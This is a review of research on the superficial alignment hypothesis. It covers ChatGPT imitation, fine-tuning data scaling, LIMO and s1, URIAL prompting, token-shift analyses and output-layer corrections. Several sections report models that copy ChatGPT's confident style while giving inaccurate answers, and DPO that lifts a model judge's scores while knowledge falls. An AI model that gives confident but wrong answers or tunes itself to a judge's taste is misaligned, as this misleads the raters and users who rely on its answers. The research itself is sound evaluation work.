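In early 2023 several groups tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the tuned models came close to ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers, for example, claimed 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*. They gathered about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat service Discord. They tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two sizes of LLaMA (7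 and 13 billion) on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of imitation data.

About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated roughly 70 percent of the imitation model's answers as equal or better. That figure includes ties, as does LIMA's 43 percent against GPT-4. The team also left out coding prompts, on which the imitation models were weak, because crowd workers could not check the answers reliably.

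The imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse, on four tests with known answers: MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval (short programming tasks) and Natural Questions (factual questions about people and things in Wikipedia). More imitation data didn't raise scores, but a larger base model did.

The models had learned ChatGPT's style, which the team measured by comparing each model's answer with a ChatGPT answer to the same prompt. The last column of the table shows how closely a second ChatGPT answer matched the first.

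| Measure of style | Base LLaMA | 20M tokens | 150M tokens | ChatGPT again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Has a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with ChatGPT's length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The imitator had fully acquired the authoritative tone after 20 million tokens. In one example, a user asks how one reinforcement-learning algorithm improves on another. ChatGPT and the imitator both give an overview, a numbered list and a summary, but the researchers marked ChatGPT's answer as mostly correct and the imitator's as completely inaccurate. They suspect that crowd workers without expertise or much time missed errors like these. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends, though they favoured ChatGPT slightly more than the crowd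 workers' did.

Imitating ChatGPT's style had one practical benefit. Models trained on more of its output produced less toxic text, because they learned to decline requests much as ChatGPT does.

### Data that resembled the test

Gudibande and colleagues also used ChatGPT to build two narrow datasets. One contains 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions, and the other contains summaries of 200,000 passages. They tested the tuned models' summarization on news articles, scoring each summary by counting the words it shares with a reference summary.

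| Model | Training data | Natural Questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | broad imitation | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | targeted imitation | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | none | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA-13B | broad imitation | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | targeted imitation | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | | 31 | 39.9 |

Training on the targeted questions closed nearly two thirds of the gap between LLaMA-13B and ChatGPT, while training on the much larger broad dataset widened it. But 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs are unlikely to have taught the model many of the facts in the test. Natural Questions accepts only exact matches, and the prompt used to produce the pairs had asked ChatGPT for answers of "just a few words". Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to answer briefly, and some of the loss from learning to chat. Gudibande and colleagues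 suspect that conversational training data conflicts with the format of the tests. The summary results also fit their account less well than the question results do, because broad imitation raised the 7B model's score by 6.6 points, almost as much as the 7.1 points from targeted imitation.

The study's discussion agrees with LIMA that pretraining is the main source of a model's capabilities and that fine-tuning teaches the model to extract what it already has, though some readers take the study as a refutation of LIMA. Its results instead undermine the use of raters' preferences to show that an imitator has caught up with the model it imitates. The preprint, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), called imitation "a false promise". The published version softened this to say that imitation falls short in many ways but is useful for training models to follow instructions.

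### Scores that keep rising

Most of that imitation data was general conversation. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) instead trained models on the tasks they tested. They tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on increasingly large sets, from 100 examples to as many as 10,000, and scored every version.

For mathematics, the researchers used GSM8K's own training problems. Another training set contained multihop questions, which a model can answer only by answering a simpler question first. For instance, to say what government post was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in a certain film, a model must first identify her as Shirley Temple. The researchers tested the coding models on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval. For IFEval, the test with program-checked instructions, they compared training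 on Conifer, whose prompts contain many explicit constraints, with training on Dolly, whose prompts are mostly plain requests such as "How do I start running?"

In every case the score P rose with the number of examples D roughly as the power law P = aD^(1/b), where a is the predicted score for a single example and a larger b means slower growth. Ten times as much data multiplies the score by 10^(1/b). For Llama-3-8B on mathematics, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66, so each tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by about 1.35. The table applies the published coefficients for Llama-3-8B to all the tasks.

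| Task | Fitted score at 100 examples | Fitted score with more data | Growth per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 36% | 62% (7,500 examples) | 35% |
| Multihop questions | 21% | 32% (2,700) | 34% |
| IFEval, Conifer data | 46% | 64% (5,000) | 21% |
| IFEval, Dolly data | 38% | 48% (10,000) | 12% |
| Coding | 33% | 40% (10,000) | 10% |

A hundred examples are clearly too few for mathematics, but in coding they already give more than four fifths of the score that 10,000 would. In the two IFEval rows, 5,000 Conifer examples give a higher score than 10,000 from Dolly, so the kind of data can matter more than the amount.

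The formula describes only the range that the team tested. For Llama-3-8B, it would reach 100 percent on GSM8K at about 280,000 examples and exceed 100 percent with more. Each curve is also based on about six dataset sizes or fewer, and the multihop test has only 100 questions. With 1,000 multihop examples, the curve gives 28 percent, but the paper elsewhere reports 36 percent. The rise in mathematics scores is better supported. The team also found it on GSM1k, a private set of new problems in the style of GSM8K, so leaked test questions probably do not explain it.

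The same curves also support LIMA's emphasis on pretraining. Llama-3-70B, the better base model, reaches about 69 percent in mathematics with 1,000 examples, while Llama-3-8B reaches only about 62 percent with 7,500, more than seven times as many.

### What a hundred examples taught

To separate style from reasoning, Raghavendra and colleagues collected wrong answers from Llama-3 models before tuning and after tuning on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set. OpenAI's GPT-4o checked each answer for formatting and reasoning errors, and for arithmetic errors in mathematics. The models largely stopped making formatting errors after 100 examples, but their reasoning errors continued to fall as the data grew. A developer who only glanced at the 100-example model's output could conclude that it had learned the task.

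The paper supports this with correlations across training levels between the total number of mathematical mistakes and both reasoning errors (r² = 0.98) and format errors (r² = 0.93). These correlations add little, and the error counts themselves are better evidence. The correlations come from very few training levels, the two values are close, and total mistakes and reasoning errors would almost have to rise and fall together because most wrong answers contain faulty reasoning.

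The team also tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples of the task in question. GPT-4o then chose between the two copies' answers, following the instructions that LIMA had given its raters.

| Test | Accuracy: LIMA data | Accuracy: task data | GPT-4o prefers LIMA data | GPT-4o prefers task data | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% | 14.2% |
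| Multihop questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% | 23% |

On GSM8K, the specialist was right three times as often as the LIMA-tuned model, but the judge, GPT-4o, almost never chose the specialist's answer. The accuracies in the table differ by 31.8 percentage points, so the specialist was right and the LIMA-tuned model wrong on at least 31.8 percent of the problems. GPT-4o chose the LIMA-tuned model's answer on all but 15.6 percent, so it preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 16 percent. This assumes that the accuracy scores are fair to both models. GSM8K solutions have a special marker before the final number, which the LIMA-tuned model had never learned to write, so the scoring may have missed some of its correct answers.

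On the multihop questions, GPT-4o preferred the more accurate model. This may be because the two specialists write differently. The mathematics specialist had learned to write a terse series of sub-questions and sums, while the multihop specialist had learned to write that it would go step by step and then introduce its final answer, which sounds more like a chatbot. If style does explain the difference, the win rate is most misleading when the accurate answer is also the plainer one.

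### New skill or old skill drawn out

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the superficial alignment hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification". Part of their case depends on stating the hypothesis more strongly than LIMA did. In their version, a model learns its knowledge "entirely" in pretraining, and a few examples "can saturate" its performance on a task. LIMA wrote "almost entirely" and claimed only that a small set of examples could tune a model sufficiently well. The rising curves refute the saturation claim for mathematics and multihop questions, but they do not show whether the extra examples created an ability or made an existing one more reliable. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) responds to such critics with a measure based on the shortest program that reaches a given score.

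In another experiment, the team used facts that the base model could not have learned. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ends, and wrote two questions about each. For example, one direct question was which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and one two-step question was who that artist's father is.

When the prompt described the event, the base model correctly answered 34 percent of the two-step questions, and a copy tuned on LIMA's data answered 48 percent. A copy trained on multihop reasoning answered 71 percent, although its training data included nothing about the events. The general chat data improved the score less than half as much as the reasoning data did. But the reasoning data had the same two-step form as the test, so some of its advantage may come from familiarity with that form.

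Fine-tuning could also put new facts into the model's parameters. After training on the events, the base model's score on the direct questions rose from 8 to 65 percent, but this is largely memorization because it had trained on those same questions. Its two-step score, which is a better test of whether it could use the facts, rose from 12 to 37 percent.

One result in the same experiment supports LIMA. Reasoning training raised the score on direct questions from 8 to 32 percent before the team supplied any news. The training data ended before the events, so the rise must come from better use of information the model already had or from better guessing.

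### Nineteen benchmarks against one judge

Feuer and colleagues looked at many published datasets instead of enlarging one dataset at a time. Their collection of ground-truth tests, SOS-Bench, contains 152,380 questions from 19 existing benchmarks, grouped into world knowledge, instruction following and safety. For comparison, they ran Arena-Hard, a preference benchmark in which a version of GPT-4 judges answers to 500 prompts.

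They built it because preference rankings of eight strong models agreed weakly with ground-truth rankings. Chatbot Arena's human votes agreed better with the ground-truth tests than Arena-Hard's model judge did (0.68 against 0.40 with HELM, and 0.65 against 0.51 with LiveBench), so some of the disagreement may come from the model judge and not from preferences in general. But with only eight models, the standard formula gives the 0.40 a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.4 to 0.9.

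The team then compared versions of Llama-3-8B tuned on datasets of very different sizes. Models tuned on larger datasets tended to score higher in all three groups of tests, especially in instruction following. Dataset size and prompt diversity predicted scores better than the curation method did. Only Arena-Hard, which uses a model judge, did not follow this pattern. LIMA's finding that quantity made no difference also came from a model judge, so the two results are compatible.

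The comparison is imperfect evidence about dataset size because datasets from different developers also differ in prompts, sources and resemblance to the tests. When the team repeated the analysis with Mistral-7B, the trends were the same but the correlations were weaker. The training schedule may also have put small datasets at a disadvantage. The team trained its own Llama models for at most two passes through the data, whereas LIMA's developers chose a version from between the fifth and tenth passes.

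Feuer and colleagues also argue that broad datasets beat specialized ones even in the fields the specialized ones cover. In coding, the best general model scored 18.6 percent, while a model tuned on 800,000 coding examples scored 9.3. The evidence in mathematics is weaker, because the best general model scored 13.8 and a model tuned on 860,000 mathematical solutions scored 13.0, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. These results are compatible with the gains from targeted data found by Gudibande and Raghavendra, whose training examples closely resembled their tests. A specialized coding dataset doesn't necessarily resemble LiveBench's coding questions.

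### A judge's score that doubled

In another experiment, the team further trained three instruction-tuned models with DPO on about 60,000 comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset. The table gives their scores before and after.

| Instruction-tuning data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu (330,000 examples) | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
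| Magpie (450,000) | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat (200,000) | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

Magpie's Arena-Hard score more than doubled after DPO, while its world knowledge score fell by 1.8 points. All three models lost some knowledge, and the losses exceed the half-point margin of error on each score. The changes in instruction following are within the margin of error, which is about 3.5 points for those scores. Magpie's 5-point gain in safety is well beyond the margin, so DPO improved something other than the judge's ratings. It is harder to say what, because 45 percent of the safety questions come from BBQ, the bias test whose scores Desai and colleagues found to follow reasoning ability.

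Comparing the rows gives stronger evidence than comparing before and after. With DPO, the Magpie model scored below the Tulu model on knowledge, instruction following and safety, but the judge rated its answers above GPT-4's baseline answers more than three times as often as it did the Tulu model's. Feuer and colleagues attribute such results to the judge's stylistic preferences, which they tested separately by altering answers.

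Preference optimization may not always cause this loss of knowledge. The models were all small, and the paper cites earlier work that found such losses only in small models. With another method, ORPO, the UltraChat model's knowledge score rose slightly, from 23.2 to 23.6, while its Arena-Hard score rose to 11.5 and its safety score fell by almost 5 points. The size of the UltraChat model's Arena-Hard gain is uncertain because the paper gives the starting score as 9.2 in one place and 4.4 in another.

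Some of the measured loss could come from format. The team found that the chat template, the standard text that marks where a user's message starts and ends, could lower one Mistral model's average on LiveBench from 14.1 to 3.8. LiveBench supplies only a small part of the knowledge questions, but the example shows that a score for correct answers can change a lot while the model's knowledge stays the same.

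### Knowledge counted as honesty

SOS-Bench uses world knowledge as a proxy for honesty, counting one model as more honest than another if and only if it does significantly better on these questions. Feuer and colleagues defend this by saying that a model cannot tell the truth if it does not know it. But the rule overlooks models that know the truth and still mislead. It also overlooks models that admit they do not know an answer, which is honest though not accurate.

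The questions make the honesty label harder to defend. More than half of the 22,550 in this group come from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and another 30 percent come from a collection of reasoning puzzles. The rest include competition mathematics and programming. A model could therefore raise its honesty score by getting better at algebra. On such tests, admitting ignorance earns no more than a confident wrong answer, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally informed one that guesses only when it is fairly sure. Magpie's 1.8-point drop is evidence that DPO made the model slightly less accurate, but it doesn't show whether the model became less honest.

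### Eight hundred solutions to hard problems

In 2025, models tuned on small datasets did much better on ground-truth tests in competition mathematics. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions chosen for difficulty, diversity and quality, each paired with a long written chain of reasoning. The tuned model beat OpenAI's early reasoning model, o1-preview, by up to 27 percent on competition questions. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang et al., 2025) used 817 examples, and its model solved 57.1 percent of the problems on AIME, an American competition exam, and 94.8 percent of those in MATH, a larger set of competition problems. Earlier models trained on about a hundred times as many examples had scored 6.5 and 59.2 percent.

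These scores measure correct final answers, so a pleasant style cannot explain them. They seem to directly contradict the curves Raghavendra and colleagues drew for mathematics. The most likely explanation is a difference in the starting models. Ye and colleagues give this explanation in their version of LIMA's hypothesis, that a few examples can bring out sophisticated reasoning in models where pretraining has "comprehensively encoded" the relevant knowledge. They point out that Llama 2 trained on 1.8 trillion tokens in all, while Llama 3 trained on 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical reasoning alone.

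LIMO's own theory therefore includes the objection that such models had already seen a great deal of mathematics. The result gives a developer whose base model knows little mathematics no reason to expect the same from 817 examples. Requiring prior knowledge also makes the theory hard to refute, because its defenders can blame any failure on gaps in pretraining unless someone measures the model's knowledge beforehand by another method.

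Neither study isolates the effect of pretraining, because both started from a version of Qwen that Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions. Some of the ability that the small training sets drew out may have come from that earlier post-training. LIMA and Raghavendra et al. started from base models instead.

The examples also took a lot of work to find. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems and discarded those that a small mathematical model could solve in a few attempts, then those that much stronger reasoning models solved too often. For the later, 800-example version, described in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, wrote candidate solutions to 2,125 problems. The team kept the best solution to each problem and trained on the 800 that ranked highest. DeepSeek had trained R1 with large-scale reinforcement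 learning, so the small dataset drew on the results of a much larger training effort.

These solutions taught the model to reason at length before it answers, which is partly a matter of format. Muennighoff and colleagues made their model reason longer without any further training, by appending the word "Wait", sometimes several times, when it was about to stop. This raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 50 to 57 percent, or about two more problems out of 30. The model must already have been capable of solving the extra problems, as LIMA's hypothesis would predict. But the result also shows that a change of format can make a model more accurate, while critics usually use the word "superficial" for changes that don't improve accuracy.

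No independent team appears to have repeated LIMO's full procedure in 2026. The closest thing to a replication is s1, in which another group reached almost the same AIME score from the same starting model. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, a survey of such methods, reports that the smallest supervised sets work best with larger models, which fits the idea that a model must already have the ability. Smaller models gained more from reinforcement learning on selected problems, where 1,389 prompts did at least as well as the full pool of 8,523. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) derives conditions under which a small curated set should beat the full one, but tests its predictions on labelled photographs from ImageNet, so it offers an explanation for LIMO's success but does not confirm it.

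*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) tested whether LIMO's 32-billion-parameter model could recover when a line of reasoning had gone off track, an ability the usual benchmarks don't measure. LIMO did worst of the models compared, despite decent scores when it reasoned alone. To find out whether the small dataset was the cause, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 600 or 800 of LIMO's examples, or on about 8,000 from larger and more mixed sets. The models trained on less data did not always recover worse, but their results varied very widely from one saved version of the model to the next.

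## Comparisons of base models with their tuned versions

Benchmark scores can show that tuning helped a model without showing what it changed. Several teams have therefore compared base models with their tuned versions, word by word or layer by layer. Others have looked for the smallest change that makes a base model act like a tuned one.

### How the base model ranks the tuned model's words

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a tuned model answer a question by always taking its most probable next token. For each token in the answer, they gave the base model the same question and the preceding part of the answer, then checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's token. They call a token unshifted if the base model also ranked it first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

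In an example with an invented exchange and invented ranks, a user asks whether bats are blind, and the tuned model answers, "Great question! No, bats can see."

| Token | Great | question | ! | No | , | bats | can | see | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's rank | 60 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Type | shifted | unshifted | unshifted | shifted | unshifted | unshifted | marginal | unshifted | unshifted |

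Six of the nine tokens are unshifted. The base model would probably not have opened with a compliment, but after "Great question! No," it continues much as the tuned model does.

Across 1,000 real prompts, 77.7 percent of the tokens chosen by Meta's chat version of Llama-2-7B were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2 percent were among its top three. Lin and colleagues called the remaining tokens "shifted". They found similar results for two other pairs of models, with 5 to 8 percent of tokens shifted overall. The shifted tokens were mostly greetings, words that introduce a list or a closing reminder, and safety language such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry". Tokens that carried facts were mostly unshifted, such as "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length in one answer.

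Shifts were more frequent early in the answer. Soon after the fifth token, the tuned model's choice was on average among the base model's five most likely tokens. Some of the decline in shifts may have little to do with tuning, since most text becomes easier to predict as the context grows. Lin and colleagues take the results as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

The 5 to 8 percent figure depends on counting second and third choices as agreement. Llama-2-7B's first choice differed from the chat model's at 22.3 percent of positions. The method also looks only at text the tuned model wrote and gives the base model that text up to each point, so the base model never has to continue from its own mistakes. *BehaviorBox* (2025) compared how well base and tuned models predict the same text and found that Llama-2-7B's chat version was worse overall, with a perplexity more than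 4 points higher. The chat version was better at predicting conversational phrases and common multi-word constructions, which fits the idea that tuning mostly teaches a way of speaking.

### When one token changes the answer

In the bats example, "Great" and "No" each count as one shift, even though only "No" affects what the answer claims. The words after "No" look unshifted because the base model is continuing a denial it would not have started. Refusals can also depend on the first few tokens. Words such as "cannot" and "However" may therefore be part of an answer's substance, even though they look like stock phrases.

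Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give a formula for how much a change at one point in an answer matters. They start from the probability that the whole answer meets some standard, such as being safe or correct. A small change in the model's next-token probabilities at one point changes that probability by

p × Σ q(i) × Δπ(i),

where p is the probability that the model reaches that point, q(i) is the chance that the answer meets the standard if token i comes next, Δπ(i) is the change in the probability of token i, and the sum covers all possible tokens.

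Suppose answers to the bats question are correct 95 percent of the time after "Great question! No" and 5 percent of the time after "Great question! Yes". If tuning moves 0.6 of the probability from "Yes" to "No", the chance of a correct answer from that point rises by 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.54. Moving the same amount of probability from "can" to "do" later in the sentence would not change the chance of a correct answer, because "bats can see" and "bats do see" are equally correct.

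Huang and colleagues conclude that earlier tokens typically matter more, because a model is more likely to reach any particular short opening than any particular long passage. That holds for a change at one specific point, but if tuning changes what the model does late in all its answers, the combined effect can be just as large.

Even when tuning changes few tokens, finding the right ones to change may be difficult. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares this to chess. A weak program might agree with a strong one on 95 percent of moves, but working out which moves to change, and how, could still be very complicated.

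*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The base and trained models' predictions were almost identical at more than 83 percent of token positions for one version and more than 98 percent for the other. The team then had one model write solutions with a small fraction of the tokens taken from the other. Adding the trained model's tokens to the base model's solutions gradually recovered the gains in accuracy from training, and adding a similarly small number of the base model's tokens to the trained model's solutions erased them.

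The trained models mostly chose among tokens that already had a high probability under the base model, which fits LIMA's claim that the ability comes from pretraining. But the experiment also shows that changing a small share of tokens can account for a large gain in accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning changed the predictions at many more positions, so not all post-training is this sparse.

### A prompt instead of training

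If tuning mostly changes style, a prompt might be enough to produce the same behaviour. Lin and colleagues tested this without changing the base model's parameters. They used URIAL, a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens placed before the user's question. The prompt describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and gives three sample exchanges. In one, a user asks how to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant sympathizes, refuses and suggests going to the authorities. The other two cover how to interrogate a suspect lawfully and what types of renewable energy exist, and their answers have a greeting and a numbered list.

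The team collected 1,000 test prompts, including some from LIMA and AlpacaEval. GPT-4 graded the answers to 800 ordinary prompts from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. ChatGPT graded the answers to 200 harmful or provocative prompts for safety. The table shows some of these grades, with the average of all six in the last column.

| Model | Helpful | Factual | Engaging | Safe | Average |
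|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, simple template | 3.05 | 3.14 | 3.09 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Llama-2-7B, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.16 | 4.65 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama-2-7B, Meta's chat version | 4.10 | 4.26 | 4.70 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B, URIAL | 4.57 | 4.50 | 4.74 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
| Mistral-7B, official tuned version | 4.36 | 4.29 | 4.47 | 4.75 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B, URIAL | 4.72 | 4.65 | 4.85 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
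| Llama-2-70B, Meta's chat version | 4.50 | 4.54 | 4.75 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

The two stronger base models had higher averages with URIAL than their official tuned versions did. Human comparisons agreed with the model judges 87.8 percent of the time. In one case, tuning seems to have made the model lose a fact. Mistral-7B with URIAL correctly answered that Facebook's parent company had changed its name to Meta, while the tuned version answered that the name had not changed.

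The factuality column, however, reports GPT-4's grades rather than a count of correct answers. Llama-2-7B scored 3.56 with ordinary examples in a plain style and 4.16 with URIAL's restyled examples and added instructions. Either the new prompt made the answers more accurate or their style led GPT-4 to grade them higher.

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested URIAL in ways that depend less on style. For Llama-2-7B, URIAL closed 91 percent of the gap between the base model and the chat version in GPT-4's factuality grades. It closed only 21 percent of the gap on TruthfulQA, where two specially trained models judge whether answers are true and informative, and 6 percent on GSM8K. The prompt worked better with Llama-2-13B, closing 56 percent of the TruthfulQA gap and 43 percent of the GSM8K gap. Lin and colleagues themselves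 say that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need tuning.

### Does the prompt really match tuning?

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on nine base models, including the base model of GPT-4. They used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to a question and a follow-up from 1 to 10. Averaged over the two turns, all nine base models scored lower with URIAL than their official tuned versions did. The table shows five of them.

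| Base model | First turn: URIAL | First turn: tuned | Second turn: URIAL | Second turn: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B, v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B, v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On the first turn, URIAL led only with Llama-2-70B and the older Mistral-7B, the same two models with which it led in the original study. The original finding therefore did not extend to the other models.

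Some of the second-turn deficit comes from URIAL's prompt, which contains no follow-up questions. When Zhao and colleagues added a second turn to the prompt's examples, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the tuned version's 7.73. LIMA had improved similarly after its developers added 30 dialogues.

The settings for choosing tokens also made a large difference. Lin and colleagues had always taken the most probable token, with a penalty for repetition. With these settings, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. Much of the prompt's apparent effect may therefore come from less random sampling. The tuned model's scores hardly changed with the settings, so tuning makes good answers less dependent on them.

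Developers had trained the official versions on far more data than a prompt can hold. For a fairer comparison, Zhao and colleagues tested prompting and fine-tuning with the same high-quality examples. With Mistral-7B v0.2, the two methods had almost the same first-turn scores with up to 50 examples. Beyond that, only fine-tuning kept improving. With Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to catch up. Fine-tuning was clearly better on the second turn with both models, although the examples had only one turn. So a prompt can match a small amount of tuning on single questions, but tuning generalizes better to conversations.

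Zhao and colleagues also changed URIAL's examples to find out what the model takes from them. Keeping only the answers barely lowered Mistral-7B v0.2's first-turn score, from 6.99 to 6.94. Pairing each question with a random answer from the same category, such as coding, lowered it to 6.24, and using answers from other categories, which usually have the wrong style as well as the wrong content, lowered it to 4.13.

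### Training without the instructions

Hewitt and colleagues found that training also works without instructions. They trained Llama-2-7B on LIMA's responses alone, then used AlpacaEval with a correction for length to compare both this model and the base model with one trained on the complete examples. The model trained only on responses won 43.3 percent of its comparisons, and the base model won 2.4 percent.

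Even without instruction tuning, the base model can apparently match responses to instructions. In 80.4 percent of cases, it assigned a higher probability to an instruction's matching response than to a response to some other instruction. The instruction-tuned model did so in 77.4 percent. A base model seems to give good responses a lower probability than text that isn't a response at all, such as a further question.

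The training responses also don't need to look like a general assistant's. Hewitt and colleagues trained other copies of Llama-2-7B on a single task each and compared them with the same instruction-tuned model. Against that model, the copy trained on GSM8K's math problems won 23.7 percent of comparisons, the one trained on poems won 22.9 percent, and the one trained on short programs won 16.9 percent. Their answers to unrelated questions were mostly ordinary prose, though the math-trained model often ended them with four hash signs and a number, the way GSM8K marks a final answer. Training on chess games didn't help, because the model answered nearly everything with chess moves.

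The team then multiplied the base Llama-2-7B model's token probabilities by factors from three handwritten rules, without fine-tuning the model. One rule made the model more likely to stop as an answer grew longer, another penalized repeated tokens, and the third raised or lowered the probabilities of 15 fixed words. With all three, the model won 24.4 percent of comparisons. Removing any one rule reduced this to between 10.4 and 16.3 percent.

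These rules cannot contain facts about the user's question, so any useful content in the answers must come from pretraining. But winning a quarter of comparisons against a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 1,000 examples is a low standard. Hewitt and colleagues say that only one of their three printed examples from the rule-based model is a good answer. When asked how US states got their names, one of the single-task models follows the instruction but falsely says that Kentucky is named after a Colonel James Kent.

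### What a new output layer can reproduce

Chen, Perin and colleagues tried to measure how much of tuning is superficial. A language model processes text through many layers, which produce a list of numbers h for the current position. The output layer, a matrix W, then turns h into a score for every possible next token. The team froze the base model's earlier layers, replaced W with W + ΔW, and trained ΔW to bring the base model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to the tuned model's. Training ΔW can change the token scores, but the model still processes the preceding text exactly as the base model does. The researchers define superficial knowledge as whatever ΔW can learn.

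They tested toxicity, compliance with harmful requests, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. The table shows the share of the tuned model's improvement over its base model that the new output layer reproduced.

| Base model | Toxicity | Harmful requests | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 100% | 94% | 53% |
| Llama-2-13B | 100% | 100% | 67% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 93% | 74% | 25% |
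| Qwen (3B) | 100% | 100% | 74% | 38% |

The paper's headline figures, 58 percent for mathematics and 78 percent for TruthfulQA, combine results from the two Llama models. The share for mathematics is much lower with Mistral and Qwen. The new layer reproduced nearly all the safety improvement, at least on these prompts.

One GSM8K problem asks for the total cost of 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model adds the three prices and gets $203. With the new output layer, it correctly works out the subtotals of $204, $160 and $330 but adds them up to $894. The tuned model gets the right total, $694. Another problem asks how far a man runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The base model gives 180 metres with either output layer, and the tuned model gives the correct answer, 540. Chen and colleagues conclude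 that the remaining difference is the ability to reason and to connect information across the text.

The new layer reproduced the first ten or so tokens of the tuned model's answers almost perfectly, and the remaining differences came later. Shifts may be rarer late in an answer, but they are harder to imitate there. The total in the pastry problem is wrong because of one such token, an 8 in place of a 6.

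"Superficial" has a technical meaning here that is broader than surface style. Llama-2-7B's output matrix contains about 131 million numbers, which can store much more than a polite tone. With the new layer, the model multiplied before adding in the pastry problem, so its method improved as well as its presentation. The team had also trained the layer on other questions from the same four datasets, so it may have learned some habits specific to those tests. A prompt, a set of rules and a large matrix are also hard to compare without a common measure, such as program length.

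Part of what the layer learned seems to be general. In a variant that works from the model's token scores instead of h, the team learned a correction from the 7B models and applied it to Llama-2-13B. The 13B model's accuracy rose from 6.6 to 16.8 percent on GSM8K, and its score on TruthfulQA rose from 23 to 55 percent.

### Changes deeper in the network

The part of tuning's effect that the output layer cannot reproduce could be new knowledge or a change in how earlier layers use what the model already represents. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a rescaling and a rotation of the pretrained parameters approximate the effect of post-training, and interprets this as reorienting what pretraining built. A rotation can have large effects, however, so this finding does not show how much the model's answers change.

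Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, directly tested whether post-training changes what a model represents or how it uses that information in its answers. He compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their tuned versions. To measure what a model represented, he trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact about a text from the model's internal state. He then asked the model about the same fact.

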